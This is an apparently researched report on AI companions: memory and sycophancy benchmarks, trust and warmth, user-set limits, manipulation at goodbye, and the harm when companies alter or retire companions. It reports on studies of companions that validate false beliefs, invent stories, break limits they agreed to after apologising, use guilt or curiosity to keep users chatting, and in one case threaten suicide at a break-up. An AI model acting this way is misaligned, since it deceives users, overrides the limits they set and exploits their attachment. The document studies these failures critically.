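Deleting something completely can take several steps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a secret, Ines would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first shared it, and any copies in the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Deleting a Claude chat also doesn't delete the notes made from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Replika advises users to delete memories only when necessary, because its character may fail to recall certain details afterward.

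### What memory does for the user

Memory saves people from repeating themselves, which matters most to someone with a long illness or a recent bereavement. It can also make advice fit better, for example by keeping beef out of recipes for a vegetarian. PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a stored note. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of them, Gemini 3 Pro on 4%, and the older GPT-4o on 53%.

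People also like to feel known, although memory did little for attachment in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

Companions also need memory to detect the harmful patterns that Kirk and colleagues want them to catch early. A companion can only point out that Ines used to mention her sister every few days, and hasn't for a month, if it has a record of their conversations. The risk is that the same record will make its replies more agreeable.

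### How stored notes change the answers

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

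Each model answered without any background, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The profile raised the share of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30%), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%), and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%). The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversations but not with the profile.

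Oddly, the summary profile had more effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. If they are right, part of the harm comes from how developers tell a model to use its notes, which is easier to fix than the notes themselves. The sample was small, and the researchers had to build their own memory system because companies don't give outsiders access to theirs.

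PersistBench tests 18 models on invented users with about ten notes each. In 200 of its questions, the notes contain a belief or self-image that shouldn't affect the answer. Another 200 test whether the model wrongly brings notes from one part of the user's life into an answer about another, such as memories of school into a reply about health. The table gives the share of questions each model failed.

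| Model | Gave way to a stored belief | Let unrelated notes in | Failed to use a note it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 86% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These figures look worse than what a user would see. In the first two columns, a model failed a question if any of three replies failed. If the replies were independent and all the questions equally hard, GPT-5.2's 59% would mean that a single reply fails about 26% of the time (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.59). If the same questions failed every time, it would mean 59%, and the true rate lies somewhere between. Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. The ranking of models is therefore more informative than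 the percentages. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, so the notes caused many of them.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without several memory systems on 1,700 items. It tests for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving much the same answer to different questions, and agreeing too readily. Without memory, GPT-4o mini scored 83 out of 100, where a higher score means fewer faults. It scored 56 with a simple search of past conversations and 40 with a more elaborate system that summarises them. Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

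One of their tests matters particularly for companions. It checks whether the model says so when the user refers to something that isn't in the stored record, instead of playing along. GPT-4o mini scored 68 on this without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Ines might ask whether the assistant remembers her sister shouting at her at Christmas, and it might confirm a quarrel she never described, which would look to her like independent confirmation of her account.

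Hu and colleagues also examined attention, which is how heavily a model weighs each part of its input as it writes. After they adjusted for length, the notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This fits the faults they saw, though attention doesn't prove what decided an answer.

### Where the agreement comes from

Researchers at Meta, which runs its own AI assistant, compared several possible sources of sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each inviting agreement that might not be deserved. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile made little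 difference, which suggests that the profile's content matters as well as any instruction to use it. When about 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) of other conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added between 2 and 4 points.

The increase is much smaller than most of the increases Jain and colleagues found. The user was in the wrong in all of their stories, and several of their models were older. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to resist profiles better, though Claude Opus 4.5's result on PersistBench is a reason not to rely on that. None of these studies covers models released in the summer and autumn of 2026.

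Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the standard explanation that people's ratings teach models to flatter. In three large collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was right. This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery, but not by much in the cases that concern companions. In votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morals or other people, such as an unfair account of a quarrel. Those raters also had no relationship with the chatbot, whereas Ines rates her assistant after months of using it.

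### One note and three replies

Suppose Ines had a tense phone call with her sister in April and complained about it to the assistant that night. The assistant stored the note "thinks her sister resents her". In June she asks it, "Should I go to my sister's birthday?"

Without the note, the assistant might reply, "Yes, if you'd like to see her. You can always leave early if you're tired." This is sensible but generic, and it doesn't address her probable reason for asking.

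If the companion mirrors the note back, it might reply, "You don't owe anyone an evening where you don't feel welcome. Given how much she resents you, it's fine to protect your energy and stay in." This reply treats Ines's belief as a fact, though it sounds the most understanding of the three. The only evidence for the resentment is what Ines felt on one evening two months ago.

A companion that used the note well might reply, "I'd lean towards going. In April you felt that she resented you, but I've only heard about one phone call. Has anything happened since? If a whole evening seems too much, you could go for an hour." This reply treats the note as a record of how Ines once felt, and gives her a chance to say that her feelings have changed.

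Ignoring the note can also be unsafe. If her sister had been cruel to her for years, a cheerful "yes, go" would be poor advice. So a tester has to see the note as well as the reply, and compare replies with and without the note, as these studies do.

A mirrored reply could also lead to events that seem to support it. If Ines stays at home, her sister may be hurt and call less. Ines would then tell the assistant, which would store a second note that seems to confirm the first. Nobody has measured how often this happens, because the studies of memory looked at single answers or short conversations.

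### What an intimate record adds

A companion's notes also gather private details of someone's life in one place, where they are easier to misuse than when scattered across months of chat. Replika's *Profile Information* says that users can ask their character, "What do you know about me?" Anyone who picks up the user's unlocked phone can ask the same question. The notes also cover people who never agreed to be included. Replika usually remembers the friends and relatives that a user mentions, and Ines's assistant may hold the details of her sister's divorce.

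The provider may use these records for its own purposes, which someone who confides in a companion about her marriage may not expect. OpenAI may train its models on the chats and remembered information of people with personal accounts, unless they switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Google uses chats that people import from other assistants to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

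Software can also infer things that a user never stated. After the two weeks of Jain and colleagues' study, the models guessed each student's political views. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%, although much of the conversation concerned coursework and everyday tasks. When a model guessed accurately, its explanations of political topics also moved closer to the student's own views. Meta's assistant personalises replies using interests that the company derives from people's activity on its other products, including the ads they look at. By contrast, Mistral, a French developer, says its assistant's memory stores only what users have explicitly written.

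Memory can also make a companion harder to leave. When someone deletes a Replika account, Replika permanently removes the character, the chat history and the photos. Mozilla Foundation's undated review, *Replika*, complained that users couldn't delete their messages without deleting the whole account. So a user who regrets one confession may have to choose between keeping it on file and losing everything she shared with the companion. Lange's worry about the provider's power applies here, because the company holds both the companion and the only full record of the relationship. Even someone who has come to dislike a companion may stay to avoid losing a year of conversations.

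### Scope, expiry, editing and export

Developers can limit memory by controlling which notes the model receives for each answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tried keeping only notes above a similarity threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0% to 60%, the failure rate for unrelated notes fell from 50% to zero, and the rate of sycophancy, or giving way to stored beliefs, fell from 88% to 14%. But at 60% the models failed on 97% of the questions that needed a note, up from 20%, so the filter had done little more than switch memory off. Having another AI model choose the notes cut the failure rate for unrelated notes to 31% but hardly affected sycophancy. That makes sense, because a note like Ines's is relevant to a question about her sister, and any good filter would let it through.

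Limiting the scope of memory therefore helps most with notes that don't belong in an answer at all. ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a project's memory separate from everything else, and Claude doesn't store information about health, religion or politics unless the user allows it. But a companion that left out everything personal would lose most of its value to someone like Vera.

For notes that do belong, how the model uses them matters more. An optimisation program that learned from the models' mistakes wrote the instruction that gave the best balance in PersistBench. Under that instruction, the model had to sort notes by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest going further and withholding the profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement. An assistant could do this for Ines by working out its advice without the note, then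 using the note only to decide how to phrase it.

Expiry would remove or revise notes as they go out of date. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that ChatGPT now updates its memories of events as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went" after the trip. Feelings such as resentment are harder to handle because they have no set end date. Software could store the date beside a note about a feeling and ask the person after a couple of months whether it still holds. PersistBench's experiments tested instructions and filters rather than expiry, and there is no good evidence yet on whether expiry makes answers less sycophantic.

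Letting users edit the notes kept about them helps protect their privacy and correct plain mistakes. Claude's list of topics is better for this than ChatGPT's partial summary, and Replika's deeper layer can't be edited in the same way. Jain and colleagues also propose showing which notes affected each reply, as ChatGPT now does in part, though Yun and colleagues would do so only when users ask. But editing is a weak defence against sycophancy. Ines would keep the note "thinks her sister resents her" because she does think so.

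Export makes it easier for a user to leave because she can take her notes elsewhere. Google, in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, admits that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Its import tool gives the user a prompt to paste into her old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about her. She can also upload whole chat histories. Anthropic calls its import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, which are most of what a companion's user would want to bring.

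None of these tools transfers the companion's character, though some people try to rebuild a lost companion from old chats. An export also carries over old mistakes. If Ines moved to another assistant in June, the note about her sister would go too, probably without the date or the phone call that prompted it, so she would do well to read the file before uploading it.

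## Do trust and boundaries hold in practice?

Ines can delete a wrong note, but she still won't know how far to trust the assistant that wrote it. Her trust is warranted if it matches how competent the assistant is and whose interests it serves. She also needs the assistant to keep to the limits she sets, such as not talking past eleven at night.

### When trust is warranted

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that an assistant deserves trust if it can do what it should and if it serves the user's values and interests. They apply both tests to the company too, because the developer needs the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. People can also trust too little and miss out on a good assistant's help.

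Users get much better evidence of an assistant's competence than of whose interests it serves. Ines can see whether the advice about her colleague worked, but she can't see what the company trained the assistant to maximise. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend that picks holidays to suit her, but it is designed to favour companies that have paid for access. Even if every trip went smoothly and she had good reason to trust its competence, she would be wrong to trust that it put her interests first.

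### How warmth affects trust

People can be more interested in using a friendly AI adviser even when its guidance is worse. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an extroverted AI adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser emphasized the benefits of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks, and it scored less than half as high on one measure of guidance (0.122 against 0.26). Participants were still more interested in using it.

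Warmth can also make a system less competent. In a summary of their warmth-training experiments, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that the warmer models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Agreement may also win people over. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that an AI that shared people's opinions affected them much more than one that matched their personality.

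*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a trial in which 407 people decided whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as its experts recommended. Participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Some got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis, some got one that explained its points through their job or hobbies, and others got both features or neither. Either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive than the plain version, while the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither feature affected persuasion by raising trust.

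In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant had shown no expertise in flood barriers, and the researchers had written the dispute so that neither side was right. Fluent argument may therefore be enough to make people defer to an AI. The trial is weaker evidence about companions, because a few emojis in one conversation convey much less warmth than a companion can over months.

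*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews research in which people saw warmer chatbots as less risky but no more acceptable. It also cites a study in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. A companion that seems human could therefore keep its user's trust after mistakes that should have reduced it.

### How trust forms and breaks in companion use

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Six had used general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the rest had used companion apps. Thirteen also shared screenshots of their chats.

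Companions gained trust by agreeing with users and remembering what they said. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. It also brought up small details from days before, which made her feel that it really cared. Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place, and it recommended a nearby restaurant. When she found the restaurant, the companion claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made that up, but she felt less lonely.

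These moments are weak evidence of whose interests a companion serves. The restaurant question was at least a small test of competence, and the companion answered it well but supported its answer with a false story.

Repairing a relationship after an argument can also make the company money. The AI boyfriend of the woman who gave up easily would block her when they argued, and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay to continue. The forum writers who favour a two-way view of trust want the AI to make amends after letting someone down, but here the user had to repair the relationship.

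### The limits at stake and who sets them

People who use companions care about at least four kinds of limit. The last column gives examples from Chen and Hiniker's study.

| Limit | Who sets it | Example of a limit | What happened to one or more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and intimacy | The user | No sexual talk | The companion turned ordinary questions into sexual ones |
| Claims to feel or to be human | The developer | No invented life story | The companion insisted that it truly existed |
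| Time and frequency | The user or the service | Stop at eleven | The companion kept asking follow-up questions |
| The place of other people | Both | Encourage her to see friends | The companion messaged a user who was visiting her boyfriend to ask why she wasn't with it |

Users and developers may want different things. One autistic participant's companion claimed to be autistic too, with a family that disliked it for that. He said it helped his mental health that they could relate to each other. A developer that banned invented life stories to enforce honesty would also take away something he valued and paid $40 for.

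Responsibility for setting limits is hardest to divide between developer and user when the limits concern other people in the user's life. A developer can train its model not to disparage a user's friends, but only the user knows which friends are good for her.

### How users negotiate, and why a limit may not last

A user can correct the companion during a conversation, write custom instructions that the software adds to every chat, or paste a list of house rules into each new one. Suppose that in July Ines writes three rules for her assistant. It should end the conversation at eleven, ask what her sister said before it takes sides, and ask every Friday whom she has seen that week.

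The rules could fail for several reasons:

- The model no longer receives them. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the software drops or summarises the oldest part, which may include the rules. Ines may also forget to paste them into a new chat.
- The conversation outweighs them. Long chats can pull a model away from its instructions, so if Ines talks past eleven twice, a third time becomes more likely.
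- They conflict with the developer's aims. Training or hidden instructions may favour ending each reply with a question, which makes it harder to stop.
- The model lacks the information. A language model has no clock, so it can't stop at eleven unless the software supplies the time.

The company may also replace the model, and the new one may follow the same rules differently.

Some of these problems have simple fixes. The software could enforce a bedtime itself, as a phone's screen-time limit does. A rule about taking sides is harder to enforce because the model has to judge when it applies.

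A model can agree to a limit and then ignore it. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study used Character.AI and disliked how her companion sexualised their conversations. When she told it to stop, it apologised, then started again. The woman who had sent the travel photo made a similar complaint to her companion, which replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. An apology adds text to the conversation, which may or may not affect the next reply, but it doesn't retrain the model.

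Some users adjusted to their companion's behavior instead. When one woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend, she started describing him to it as her "boy best friend", and it responded a little better.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Ending a conversation is the simplest limit a user can set. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye before they leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

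The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked each reply to the goodbye for six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, acting hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in replies from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the rate was far higher than the team had expected.

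The rate depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which friends also do. Without those replies, the rate would still be at least 24.6%. The audit used simulated users who had only just met the companion, and the apps may have changed since 2025. It also doesn't show whether anyone intended the behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from developers' instructions or from training, but Flourish shows that a company can avoid it.

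In an experiment to measure the effect on real people, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Said it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
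| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanded an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Said it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues say that the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times. The baseline was very low, since people who got a neutral goodbye rarely wrote again, and the strongest tactic kept people in the chat for only a minute and a half. But someone who says goodbye to a companion every night would encounter such tactics often.

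People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the other tactics drew replies partly by making them angry. Among 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. A second experiment found that the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a bond.

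The most effective tactic may not drive users away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion said it needed the user, 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm, and 43, no worse than neutral, after it promised one more thing. A company that watched for complaints could drop the crude tactics and keep the effective one. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who noticed the manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, so learning to recognise the tactic may help.

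### When the companion seems to need the user

Guilt didn't explain why people kept chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for anyone. In the longer relationships that Chen and Hiniker studied, some users did feel responsible. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, but it kept asking whether she really did and wouldn't accept her assurances. She came to think it might need company more than she did.

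General assistants did this too. A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He had wanted sympathy but ended up asking the chatbot what was wrong.

In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear, and it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come partly from the persona. The developer is still responsible, because it could have stopped any character from making such a threat.

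Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit users' impulse to build and look after relationships, at their expense. They recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy rather than always trying to raise it.

The study shows that these things happen, but not how often. Its 16 participants included people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which chats to share. The interviews also can't establish Chen and Hiniker's claim that companies designed the behaviour. A model trained on romance novels and rewarded for long chats might act like a jealous lover even if nobody intended it to.

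A companion model could do well on Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy tests and still fail to respect a user's limits, or the reverse. The tests reward a model for standing firm against the user, but respecting a limit requires nearly the opposite, because the model has to defer to the user and keep doing so.

### Whether a companion can negotiate

On the two-way view, the user and the AI build trust by adapting to each other. Between people, negotiation works partly because both sides have something to lose. If a man agrees to turn his music off at eleven, he gives up his late evenings, and if he breaks his word he has to face his flatmate. Ines's assistant gives up nothing by agreeing to stop at eleven and loses nothing if it carries on. The companion that defended its sexual remarks sounded as if it was negotiating, but only the woman had anything at stake.

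Some philosophers think the word "trust" is a mistake when applied to AI. *Keep Trusting* reports Thomas Metzinger's view that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that talk of trust in such assistants is misplaced. Manzini and colleagues find the word useful because people depend on these systems without being sure what they will do. But they agree that an AI can't truly betray anyone, since it has no motives or commitments.

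The best reply is that Ines doesn't need a promise, only an assistant that stops at eleven every night and does better after she points out a lapse. *Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that some kinds of trust require motives that AI lacks, but argues that people can also trust something by no longer questioning whether it is doing its job, as a climber trusts a rope. Software can be consistent without feeling anything, and it might keep a limit better than a friend who is bored or lonely and wants to go on talking.

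This reply is convincing for limits that the user can check. It covers only part of warranted trust, because an assistant could keep all three of Ines's rules and still steer her in the company's interest on matters she made no rule about. A user who has stopped questioning the assistant is less likely to notice this. Manzini and colleagues suggest that people should rely on outside guarantees when they can't know the other side's motives and its interests may conflict with theirs. Patients, for example, rely on the licensing system when they see an unfamiliar doctor. The company behind the assistant can make a commitment and face consequences for breaking it, so if Ines is negotiating with anyone, it is with the company.

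### How to tell whether a limit has held

Testing whether a companion respects a user's limits requires recording lapses over months, because users may forget or forgive them. Each user would start by writing down a limit that other people could check. Researchers would then count how often the companion could have broken it and how often it did. For example, if a user bans discussion of a former husband and he never comes up, the ban hasn't been tested. Researchers would need to include new chats, very long chats and the weeks after an update, and compare these users with similar people who had set no limit.

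The standard would have to be high, because an assistant that keeps Ines's bedtime rule on 99 evenings out of 100 has only about a 16% chance (0.99¹⁸⁰) of getting through 180 evenings without a lapse. For a 90% chance, it could lapse on only about one evening in 1,700. Researchers would have to see about 5,100 evenings without a lapse to be 95% confident of a rate that low. If lapses happened at random, 29 users could provide that many evenings in six months. In practice, some users' conversations would put far more pressure on a limit than others', so the study would need many more people.

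A single lapse may matter less than whether the companion repeats it after the user corrects it. Researchers should therefore also record how often this happens, to distinguish companions that improve from those that only apologise.

They would also have to distinguish a user changing her mind from a companion wearing down her limit. One way is to let users change limits only in the app's settings, with the change taking effect the next day. Suppose Ines asks to talk past eleven at five to eleven, just after the assistant has said that it has one more thing to tell her. The rule should hold that night, and she can remove it the following afternoon if she still wants to.

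## What happens when the company changes or withdraws the companion?

Even a limit that Ines sets in the app lasts only as long as the company keeps that setting and the model behind it. A companion disruption happens when the provider changes, restricts or shuts down a user's companion. Researchers know most about two disruptions, one at Replika and one at OpenAI, because many users protested publicly.

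### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. It gave the company, Luka, 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Luka then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide, without telling them beforehand. The feature had been part of the paid subscription, and roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character. When they flirted with it after the update, it replied, "let's change the subject".

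Some users felt that a partner had rejected them. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version. According to the Harvard Gazette, Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. After users protested online, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, though only paying subscribers got the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

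The return lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who could was presumably higher. If ChatGPT had 300 million users a day, even 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

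OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and university customers could keep GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April. Everyone else's old conversations moved to newer models, so a user who reopened a chat with her companion would get replies from a different model. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, which helps only people able to build or find an app that uses it. OpenAI had said the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1's personality, but it retired GPT-5.1 too on 11 March, so a user who had moved her companion to that model had to move it again within a month.

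### What the Reddit posts show

De Freitas and colleagues compared the two cases in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The Harvard Gazette reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

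These percentages are shares of the posts about loss, so they don't show that a fifth of Replika's users became ill. In the 2024 paper, which covered 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, De Freitas and colleagues searched every post for phrases about mental health problems. Posts containing them rose from 4 (0.13%) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. They also read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

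The size of the rise in negative posts is uncertain too. The daily averages in the 2024 paper work out to about 25% negative before the Replika change and 38% after, whereas the newer analysis starts from 13%. The baseline evidently depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them. The number of posts per day also quadrupled after the change, from 93 to 374, so part of the shift may come from angry people who hadn't posted before. There is much stronger evidence that the change provoked the reaction. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, and negative posts stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month.

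Reddit users choose to post, and those who post about a companion probably use it more than most users do. De Freitas told the Gazette that he expects the average user to react in the same direction but less strongly, a prediction that can't be tested with these posts. The posts also aren't diagnoses, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on altered and lost companions, notes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on an AI as a clinical disorder.

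### When the companion seems to be someone else

Replika's characters kept their names, faces and stored facts after February 2023, yet users mourned them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to "identity discontinuity", the perception that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research in which changes in morality or personality affected people's judgements of whether someone was still the same person more than changes in memory did. Relatives of people with dementia judge in a similar way. If this holds for AI, preserving a companion's manner matters more to users' sense that it is the same individual than preserving its stored notes. A ChatGPT user with an "AI family" similarly said that the family would keep its memories under GPT-5 but wouldn't be the beings who had made them.

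In two experiments, the researchers asked people who used AI companions to imagine that the company had updated theirs that day. Each person read about one randomly chosen update and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original.

| Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|
| First experiment (320 people) | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, but users may go back to the old version | 16 |
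| The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, but users may go back | 39 |
| Second experiment (302 people) | |
| No change | 14 |
| The companion understands language much better | 21 |
| The companion can now love 600 other users at once | 40 |

The last two rows describe technical improvements. Participants rated both as making the companion more capable but still expected to mourn, particularly when the improvement made them less special to the companion. Developers who judge an update only by its test scores would miss this reaction.

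Participants were predicting how they would feel about an imagined event, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Most participants in the first experiment saw their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it, so they may have had less to lose than a Replika subscriber with a virtual spouse. The experiments show fairly clearly that a colder companion makes people expect to mourn. They are weaker evidence of why, because participants rated mourning and change of identity on the same page, and the two ratings could rise together without one causing the other.

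### How users make sense of an ending

People can react very differently to the same update. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines why, using posts from five Reddit communities. An AI model picked out about 86,000 posts that might concern the end or alteration of an AI relationship, and the researchers read and coded roughly 800 of them by hand, stopping when further posts added nothing new.

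Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. They wrote about companions "trapped" behind a safety filter, or about moving a companion's "essence" to another service by copying chat logs and character descriptions. Users who blamed the company tended to believe that the real companion was intact and that they could rescue it, and some tried repeatedly. One kept loading archived letters and conversations into a new chatbot until it glitched and, as the user saw it, died again. "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain," the user wrote.

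Users who saw the loss as final, or who had ended the relationship themselves, were more likely to look back on it and move on, though ending it could still hurt. One user who left had realised they were transgender while talking to a companion, had begun to transition, and wanted to live offline. Another wrote rules against going back, sending "one last message" or finding a replacement character, and advised against facing the separation alone.

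Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that clear endings chosen by the user are easier to bear than ambiguous ones imposed by a company. The posts are consistent with this, but people who decide to leave may already have been more ready to do so. The researchers also didn't follow users over time, so someone who sounded resolved in a post may have reinstalled the app a week later.

### Thirty disruptions compared

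Replika and GPT-4o got an unusual amount of attention. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 disruptions on 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a service, character or model. The rest changed the underlying model, removed a feature, limited how long people could talk or what they could talk about, or closed one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app. Safety or outside rules were a reason for 15 of the 30, commercial or organisational pressures for 11, and technical development for five (one event had two reasons). In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

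For 19 of these events, the researchers measured signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to companions. After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. These changes are small. If one post in 100 had shown suicidal expression before, about 1.1 would have done so afterwards. The rise in stress faded at a rate that would eliminate it in about two weeks, which is as long as the study tracked posts after each event.

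The effects were larger when the change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic talk. The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more after such changes than after others (plausible range about 10% to 91%). The odds of loneliness rose 49% more when companies gave no practical help than when they did (plausible range 7% to 108%).

Do and colleagues counted a change as a disruption only if it made the companion unavailable or users had visibly objected, so their sample leaves out other changes that people took calmly. They also had only nineteen events from which to separate the effects of four risk factors, which may be why they found no reliable extra effect for children and other vulnerable groups. The software detected suicidal expression from short sequences of words, and it might have misclassified some posts about a companion's "death".

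### Living with the company's control

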